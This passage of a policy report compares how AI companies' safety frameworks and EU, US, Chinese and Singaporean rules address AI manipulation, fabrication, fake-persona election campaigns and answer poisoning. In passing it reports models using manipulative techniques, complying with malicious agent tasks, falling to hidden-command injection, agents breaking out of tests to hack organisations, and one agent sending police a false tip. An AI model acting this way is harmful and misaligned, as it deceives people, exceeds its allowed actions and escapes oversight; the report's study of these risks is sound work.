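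When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the capability threshold and write a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, though Google may instead adjust the alert threshold if it thinks the model is still far from dangerous. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's other protections. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, closing accounts and verifying users.

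Google then assesses the remaining risk. If a model has reached a capability threshold, its developers must also write a safety case, which gives others a checkable argument that this risk is acceptable. An internal governance body decides whether to release the model.

A model reaches a misuse threshold if it adds enough expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model, Google can also consider marginal risk, the harm the model adds given the other models already available. If a rival's public model is just as good at running the savings scam and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model may add little harm. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every company uses it, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release while the scam gets easier.

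Much also depends on where a company sets its risk thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google then changed its method to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway.

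### Google's manipulation threshold

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the manipulation threshold, it said the threshold was aimed at models with powerful manipulative capabilities. Under the current wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" when interacting with people, and this could reasonably be expected to add harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that the threshold may change substantially.

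This test is demanding because it requires a change in behaviour as well as opinions, and the experiments on petitions and donations showed that one often changes without the other. Google identifies the contexts, and for Gemini 3 Pro its own experts chose the areas where severe harm seemed least remote. The framework gives no figure for how many people must suffer, or how much money they must lose, before harm counts as severe.

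The most important limit is that the harm must come from interacting with the model. Google DeepMind (2026) says the threshold concerns "direct human-AI interactions", so it could cover the savings scam, or an AI persona that argues with a voter for weeks. It doesn't cover a voter who watches a fake video, or someone who reads a hundred posts by AI personas and concludes that everybody agrees, because neither person talks to the model. Fabrication and most false consensus therefore fall outside Google's threshold, even when the same model produces them.

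Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach the threshold. The numbers follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, for protecting model weights against increasingly capable thieves. The "plus" stands for extra measures, such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

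Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework raised the recommended security level for manipulation, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks to 2+. Google thinks manipulation doesn't justify security measures that substantially slow innovation, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has ways of defending itself.

Both reasons have some support when the harm is a false belief about public affairs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it rose substantially, but a later correction reversed the effect. The reasons fit the savings scam less well, because it happens in private conversations and the money may be gone before anyone can issue a correction.

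Version 3.1 also introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches one needs a residual risk assessment, but not a safety case. Google set these levels for CBRN weapons and for the risks of misalignment and automated AI research. It has not set them for manipulation or cyberattacks, but may add more later. Until it does, a model that could enable significant but not severe harm through manipulation would not trigger this assessment, though Google's other rules would still apply.

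### How Gemini models did on the tests

Google's tests for the Gemini 3 Pro release included a smaller version of its human study, with 610 participants in the UK. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the printed cards did, and the two models did not differ significantly. The results were not close to the alert threshold, so Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold.

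Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, both when testers told it to persuade someone and when they asked it only to help a simulated user reach a decision. This had little effect on the verdict, because the framework addresses outcome harm and Google saw no evidence that the extra attempts worked better. A model can therefore use manipulative techniques more often and still pass. Google said it would keep monitoring this and look for additional safeguards.

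Outsiders can't easily tell by how much the model passed, because Google's account of the test gives no figure for the effect that would trigger an alert. Its account of the cyber tests is easier to check. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 more realistic ones, and Google took this as evidence that the model was still below the capability threshold.

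The measure also doesn't quite match the threshold. The new category's wording concerns manipulation, but the test counts every changed belief, whether the model misled the participant or gave good reasons. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the category as one for persuasiveness, which is wrong about the wording but roughly right about the test. A single conversation about a petition or a small donation is also weak evidence of what a model could do to someone's savings over several weeks.

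Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. This result does not show how much the model could change people's minds.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers manipulation at much greater length. Its assessment of whether the model reaches the capability threshold for manipulation takes up about eleven pages, more than the equivalent parts on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks combined. The chapter on safeguards has sections on how well the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse work and how well they resist attempts to get round them, but no equivalent sections on safeguards against customers using the model to manipulate people.

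### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion before Google did. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower in every category after safeguards, so a high rating for persuasion alone would have blocked a release.

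No released model received that rating, and GPT-4o and o1 were both rated medium. But the category did affect decisions. In February 2025, OpenAI offered its deep research tool in ChatGPT but withheld the underlying model from outside developers while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and dropped persuasion as a category. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion doesn't fit these criteria well, since its effects usually build up gradually and the harm from a corrupted election is hard to measure in lives or dollars.

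OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behaviour, prohibits manipulating users. Its usage rules restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. They were still publishing cases in October 2026, including the Russian campaign in Latin America. But they find operations that have already started, whereas the old category required OpenAI to make a judgement before release.

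### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has never had a persuasion threshold. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. That version had thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and listed cyberattacks for further investigation. Anthropic's usage policy bans election interference, impersonation and influence operations, and the company enforced that ban against the nine operations in its September 2026 report.

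Anthropic waited because it considered the science immature. Google gives almost the same reason for calling its threshold exploratory, but it set one anyway, and that choice has at least led to published tests.

Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft leaves deception and impersonation to the code of conduct for its AI services.

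Meta's framework of the same month covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also covers one kind of manipulation, because Meta's list of catastrophic cyber outcomes includes widespread economic damage from long-running frauds and scams carried out at scale. The savings scam would fit this description well, but a political campaign that used the same techniques to win votes would not, because its victims lose no money.

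### xAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

xAI, the developer of Grok, comes closest to naming epistemic risk as such. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the section on harmful manipulation warns that models with superhuman skill at it could run large disinformation campaigns or "erode societal epistemology". The test behind that warning is much narrower. In MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised, one AI has 15 turns to trick another into saying a secret codeword. The first AI may not say the word itself, and it loses if the other guesses what the word is.

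Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model that does badly on such a simple test is unlikely to pose a significant risk of advanced persuasion. This conclusion depends on the game measuring a simpler form of the same skill. But the opponent was Grok 3 Mini, not a person, and slipping a word into a conversation has little in common with supplying dozens of plausible claims, which seems to be what makes chatbots persuasive. xAI also tested only the single-agent version of Grok 4.20, although the multi-agent version would interest someone planning a campaign more.

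Among Chinese developers, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory addresses manipulation most extensively. In July 2025, it published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI that sets yellow and red lines for AI risks. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and crossing a red line means suspending development or release. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent models, none crossed a red line, but it placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively.

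Google, by contrast, found that its own model was far from triggering an alert. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the laboratory's yellow line marks effective influence, while Google's threshold requires that severe harm could reasonably follow. The result of an evaluation can depend more on which threshold a company chooses than on how persuasive its model is.

### Which harms each framework covers

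Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of the version it describes. For xAI, it shows what the Grok 4.20 system card covers. "Usage policy" means that a company relies on setting and enforcing rules for customers instead of on a capability threshold.

| Developer | Manipulation | Fabrication | Coordinated campaigns | Cyberattack | Answer poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
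| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Exploratory threshold | Usage policy | Threshold for personas' conversations; otherwise usage policy | Threshold | Nothing |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy | Threshold | Nothing |
| Anthropic (October 2024) | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy | Under investigation | Nothing |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy | Threshold | Nothing |
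| Meta (February 2025) | Threshold for large-scale scams; otherwise usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy | Threshold | Nothing |
| xAI (April 2026) | Tested | Not tested | Named as a danger, not tested | Tested | Nothing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | Yellow and red lines | No separate line | Tests of collusion between agents | Yellow and red lines | Nothing |

The cyberattack column looks more reassuring than it should, because companies set these thresholds with destructive or expensive attacks in mind. To set its thresholds, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage, data theft and attacks on critical infrastructure. Breaking into a county newspaper to plant one false story would probably not count as severe. But it requires many of the same skills as a severe attack, so a safeguard that stops a model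 from breaking into a power company should also make it harder to break into the newspaper.

Answer poisoning is missing for a more basic reason, which is that capability thresholds mark what a model could help someone do, while in answer poisoning the model is the target of the deception. Greater capability may even reduce the risk, if better models are better at spotting fake sources, such as a think tank with no staff. The closest measure in Google's framework is a security check of training data for signs of tampering, which would not stop an assistant from finding a planted page through a web search. xAI tests a related weakness, hidden commands in the material that an agent reads, and the attacks succeeded 33% of the time. Planted facts may be harder to filter out than planted commands, because they look like the information the user asked for.

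### How well the rules outside the frameworks work

A company can restrain a model without setting a capability threshold. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a powerful model, almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories, although its developer had stopped tracking persuasion. Instructing other models to give only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracy theories much less effective. A company can easily build in this safeguard, but someone running their own copy of an open model can leave it out.

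Having a manipulation threshold doesn't guarantee that a company's models will refuse to manipulate people either. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models agree to try to persuade someone. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models did so almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. In the later comparison, the GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse, even though Google is the only one of the three companies with a manipulation threshold. This doesn't breach Google's framework, which requires no safeguards against manipulation for a model far below the threshold. A model's willingness to help with persuasion depends on how the company trains it to refuse, and the threshold doesn't affect that until the model comes close to it.

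A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may also be more compliant when it acts as an agent. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in ordinary chat. But it complied with 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of malicious jobs for agents that includes fraud and harassment, although the testers made no attempt to bypass its safeguards. In a separate audit of agent tasks, its rate of cooperating with misuse rose from 18% to 32% when the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse. xAI attributes the increase to the model having become better at following such instructions. The test with instructions that encouraged misuse best resembles an influence operation, because whoever sets up a network of fake personas writes the operator's instructions.

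## What laws and official frameworks require

A company can change its own safety framework at any time, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework. Laws are harder to change, and they can also bind others, such as the company's customers and the social networks where those customers post.

A hypothetical mayoral election shows which duties each party has. A start-up sells an agent that runs 2,000 fake personas on a large social network, using a frontier model it rents over the internet from another company. A candidate buys the service, and for two months the personas pose as local residents who have lost faith in the rival. They mostly post opinions, so a fact-checker would find little to correct.

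### The EU's ban on manipulative practices

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern AI systems that influence people's behaviour. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that one covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and significant harm is reasonably likely.

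The ban on manipulative techniques also requires that the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Causing a false belief is therefore not enough. If the personas convince a voter that the rival is corrupt, but the voter was never going to support the rival, the ban doesn't cover the effect on that voter.

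Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the ban on manipulation applies even when there is no intention to manipulate, which is similar to Klenk's idea of manipulation as carelessness. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) allow "lawful persuasion". According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), this means influence that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

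The start-up's personas are plainly deceptive, since they hide what they are and who is paying. It is much less clear whether they cause significant harm. The Act's recitals emphasise harm to health and finances, and a voter misled about a mayor may suffer neither. The guidelines don't settle this because they lack concrete examples about elections, a gap criticised in European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act*. If a court found significant harm, both the start-up and the campaign could be liable, because the ban covers selling such a system as well as using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

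The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The start-up's agent seems to fit this category. But European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) points out that intent is hard to prove when a system has several uses. The start-up could advertise its agent as software for "community engagement" and leave customers to work out that it can also influence elections. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, after France's next presidential election.

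For now, the start-up most clearly breaches the requirement to design its agents to tell people that they are AI, because a persona that did so would be useless to the campaign.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for the developers of the underlying models, and the strictest apply only to models that pose a systemic risk. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) quotes part of the legal definition. Under that definition, a systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

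The risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

This condition suits biological weapons better than epistemic risk. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, and cloning a voice doesn't take a frontier model either. A developer could argue that manipulation isn't a systemic risk because smaller models do it nearly as well. That argument is reasonable for a single conversation but weaker for an agent that runs 2,000 personas for two months, since the most advanced models are furthest ahead at such long, complicated work.

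### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act tells these developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but is vague about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must do so another way.

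The Code's Safety and Security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The chapter emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

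This definition is wider than Google's manipulation threshold because it counts a distorted belief even if nobody acts on it, and it doesn't require the victim to talk to the model. It covers a voter who only reads the personas' posts and concludes that the whole town has turned against the rival.

But the word "strategic" excludes mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a scandal without anyone intending it. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the chapter's examples include false content and threats to democratic processes. The chapter also lists a model's tendency to produce misinformation or obscure its sources as a possible cause of risk. A company could therefore treat answer poisoning as a systemic risk, but it is not required to.

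For the developer whose model powers the personas, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. Write scenarios. One might describe a campaign that rents the model to fake local opinion before an election.
2. Gather outside information, for example from past influence operations, published research and interviews with people who might be affected.
3. Test the model with tools at least as good as a likely misuser would have. Here that means testing it as an agent with accounts and a memory. If the scenario includes phone calls, the tests should include speech.
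4. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
5. Compare the result with risk tiers that the company set in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail.
6. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards or restrict the model, then assess it again. The company can release the model only once it judges the risk acceptable.

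Before release, the developer must send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report justifying its decision. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. It can skip them if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer searches and finds nobody qualified.

The tiers are the Code's most demanding requirement on manipulation. Signatories can use a different kind of criterion for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit, but they must use tiers for the four named risks, which include manipulation. They must therefore define measurable levels of manipulative capability, including at least one that their model has not reached. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, although the frameworks they published before it appeared contained no manipulation threshold. They may since have set tiers in documents that only the AI Office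 has seen. Signatories must give the office their full framework, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

CSET criticises this secrecy and points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though fixing the tiers in advance at least stops them from changing the threshold just before a release. Companies have especially wide discretion over manipulation because there is no agreed way to measure it. For example, a company might set its tier at a 15-point shift in opinion during a ten-minute chat, which would not measure the effect of 2,000 personas who all agree.

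Time is another difficulty. The chapter considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough to measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but not whether the change lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for lasting change a month later in their largest study.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the office showed members how studying a model's real use can supplement tests done before release. This should help with manipulation, since experiments with paid participants can't show how many people will listen to a model in real use. The taskforce also discussed clauses that let a company take more risk because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe.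 The office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

### Who has signed, and how the EU enforces the rules

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers manipulation. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. No large Chinese developer is on the list, although the most automated influence campaigns reported so far ran on Chinese models. All these companies must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU.

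The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, order safeguards, and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). But the European Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

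The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of tests over the summer and hacked other organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a statement by the Commission's Henna Virkkunen that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

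Those cases are about break-ins, but they may settle whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers such incidents. If it doesn't, it probably wouldn't cover an agent that misleads outsiders during a test either, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The office may also struggle to check what companies tell it about manipulation. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* warns that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A small team can rerun a cyber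 test on a computer, but repeating Google's manipulation study would require recruiting thousands of people.

### What large platforms must do

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers the social network in the example. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the risks from how their services work and how people use them, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The law calls these "systemic risks" too, but here the term does not refer to an AI model's capabilities.

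The assessment has to consider whether people could manipulate the service with fake accounts or automation. The platform must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

This law fits the case of the fake residents better than the AI Act does, because the network can look for accounts under shared control without judging whether any opinion is true. In its election guidelines, the Commission also asks platforms to label AI-generated content clearly (Brussels Signal, *European Commission publishes disinformation guidelines for Big Tech*, 2024). But the network's duty is to manage a risk across its whole service, not to catch every operation, so it could fully comply and still overlook 2,000 accounts in one town.

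The Commission has used the law in cases involving deception. It opened an investigation into TikTok in December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled the first round of the presidential election amid allegations of a coordinated online campaign. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that many users took as proof of identity.

The two laws divide the work according to what each company can observe. A model developer can test what its model can do before anyone uses it, and can later see that one customer is writing posts for 2,000 invented residents. The network sees the posts but not the customer behind them, though it also knows who follows the accounts and how far their messages travel. Each company would find the operation more easily with the other's information. The Code encourages cooperation in general terms, but it directs reports of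 serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, so a warning may not reach the network before polling day.

The division does not hold when one company owns both the model and the platform. Under the AI Act's recitals, a developer whose model is part of a very large platform generally meets its corresponding AI Act duties by managing the risks under the Digital Services Act, unless significant new risks emerge. Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with Grok.

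Another EU law applies directly to the candidate. Since October 2025, it has required paid political messages to carry a label naming the sponsor. The campaign could hardly comply without revealing that it is behind the 2,000 supposedly independent neighbours.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its main official guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI frameworks are voluntary. In July 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI that identifies 12 risks, including "information integrity", which covers content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction or hides uncertainty, as well as large disinformation campaigns. The profile cites a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market.

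Two of the other 11 risks are also epistemic. "Confabulation" means confidently stated falsehoods, and "human-AI configuration" includes relying too much on a system. Together, the three categories cover more epistemic risk than any of the company frameworks, though no company has to follow the advice.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, on which the 2024 profile is based, to "eliminate references to misinformation". It presented this as a way to protect free speech. That concern is legitimate where officials would be judging opinions, but it barely applies to a cloned voice or a fake resident, because one can object to either without deciding which political views are true.

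NIST had already begun to move away from the subject. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the agency's agreement with its research partners no longer included work on authenticating content and tracing its origin. In early 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, then launched an initiative on agent standards. Better ways of identifying agents could help a social network find out who runs an account. But this work is mainly about keeping agents secure and compatible with one another, and much less about what they lead people to believe.

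California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with the largest models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or escaping its developer's control.

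A stolen election doesn't meet this definition, however many voters the personas deceive, because SB 53 covers deception only when it leads to death, injury or enormous financial loss. The savings scam might meet it, because the law also covers a model that commits "theft by false pretense" without meaningful human oversight. But the losses would have to exceed $1 billion and count as a single incident, which is doubtful when thousands of pensioners lose their money one at a time.

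California's law could affect manipulation indirectly, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million. If Google's manipulation threshold counts as part of the framework that the law requires, California could hold the company to it. Google could reply that manipulation falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and that the threshold is therefore voluntary.

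New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought its definition of harm close to California's, so it has the same gap.

An older and much simpler Californian law best fits the election case. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot to influence someone's vote while hiding that it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the message. The campaign could argue that its opinions are sincere, but a persona's claim to be a disappointed local is arguably part of the content. The law imposes no duty on the network or the model's developer.

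### China and Singapore

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is non-binding guidance released in September 2025 by a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre. It addresses epistemic risk unusually directly. Its category of "cognitive" risks includes the use of AI to spread fake content and sway public opinion, and the narrowing of what people see to what they already like. It also covers gradual changes, such as how dependence on AI affects learning and creativity. The framework grades risks by how a system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it.

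China's binding rules are a more troubling model for other countries. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values", and the authorities decide which content is harmful or false. A government with this power can suppress accurate reports as easily as forged ones, which is itself a serious epistemic risk.

China has no competitive national elections, so the nearest equivalent to the election case would be 2,000 invented residents attacking a local official. Whoever ran them would have trouble opening the accounts because platforms must check users' real identities, but the same rule makes real residents identifiable when they complain.

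Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. It advises them to assess the risks and limit an agent's tools and data beforehand, make specific people accountable, build in technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Most of the harms it describes happen when an agent goes wrong, such as by taking an unauthorised action. The framework would therefore have helped prevent the false tip to the police, but it is of little use against the start-up, because that agent does exactly what its owner wants.

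Singapore's binding laws are aimed at such owners. One law makes it an offence to build or alter a bot to spread false statements of fact in the country. Another, from 2024, bans realistic fakes of candidates during an election. Neither covers personas that offer only opinions under invented names, but ministers can order a platform to restrict fake accounts that work together to mislead people. This remedy is quick and direct, but it depends on trusting ministers to tell a fake movement from a real one that opposes them.

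### Who has a duty in the election case

The table sets out these duties for the fake residents. "None" means that the rules discussed here don't reach that party.

| Rules | Model developer | Start-up | Campaign | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation | Make the personas disclose that they are AI; not sell the agent if significant harm is likely | Name the sponsor of paid messages; not use the agent if significant harm is likely | Assess and reduce risks to elections, including from fake accounts |
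| NIST profile | Voluntary advice | Voluntary advice | None | None |
| California | None for this harm | None | Not use hidden bots to deceive voters | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | None for this harm | None | None | None |
| China | Follow content rules | Follow content rules | No equivalent election | Check users' identities |
| Singapore | None | Voluntary advice; not build bots to spread false facts | Not spread false facts | Restrict coordinated fake accounts when ordered |

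EU law comes closest to giving all four parties a duty, but it depends on authorities being able to enforce those duties. National authorities would handle the case against the start-up, because it built its agent on another company's model (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The AI Act applies to a seller outside the EU if people in the EU receive the agent's output, but an authority in Lisbon can't easily collect a fine from a company in Moscow.

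If the seller also runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the social network is the only party that EU authorities can both reach and expect to notice the operation.

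## Whether epistemic risks belong in these frameworks

Google tests its models for harmful manipulation, and the EU's Code of Practice makes its signatories assess the same risk, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. The argument for including epistemic risks in such frameworks has four premises:

1. Advanced AI models add real ability to manipulate people, fabricate evidence or attack the systems that people rely on for information.
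2. That ability can cause severe harm.
3. The harm exceeds what people could already do with existing tools.
4. Developers and regulators can measure the risk and reduce it at an acceptable cost.

All four must hold for the same harm. For example, a forged photograph may do serious damage, but people could forge photographs long before AI. It therefore makes little sense to accept or reject epistemic risks as a group.

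### What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

There is good evidence that AI has these abilities. In paid experiments AI has been more persuasive than elite debaters, viewers have failed to spot about half of recent fake videos, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network in every run. Bengio and colleagues also list an experiment in which AI tried to get 108 people to make errors as they worked with 40,000-word documents, and raised their error rate by 40 percentage points within half an hour.

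Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-written complaints were 9 percentage points more likely than human-written ones to win compensation. DiResta reports that propagandists working for the Iranian state had Claude help them write a doctrine for influence operations and prepare the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. That help was useful to the propagandists, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

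### The sceptics' case on severity

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot usually go looking for it. These people already have more than they can read, so a larger supply changes little. Better quality doesn't add much either, because liars could already write plausible text and edit photographs.

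According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had warned that AI could flood American voters with deepfakes. The 2024 elections were an early test of that warning. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

Bengio and colleagues likewise found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it is more effective than manipulation by people. They cite a finding that AI generated only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading. One likely reason is that it often costs more to get a message in front of people than to write it. People also hear opposing views, and have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life than in a survey.

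An invented election with a million voters shows how much depends on reach. A campaign invites everyone to chat with a persuasive AI system. If 2% finish a conversation and 3% of those change their vote, the campaign gains 600 votes:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 600

If all 600 voters had supported the only rival, the gap between the two candidates would move by 1,200 votes. That would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but few elections are that close. If every result from a 20-point defeat to a 20-point victory were equally likely, the conversations would turn a defeat into a victory about 0.3% of the time.

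Making the AI twice as persuasive would yield 1,200 votes. Raising the share of voters who finish a conversation from 2% to 40% would yield 12,000, enough to change about 6% of election results. Hardly any campaign could get 40% of voters to talk to its chatbot. The owner of a very popular assistant might reach that many, but the eight-week experiment with a secretly persuasive chatbot suggests that far fewer than 3% of those voters would change their vote. The sceptics are therefore probably right about most election campaigns. Severe harm would require much greater reach, or a situation where a few people's beliefs matter a great deal.

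### Slow effects, missed operations and rare crises

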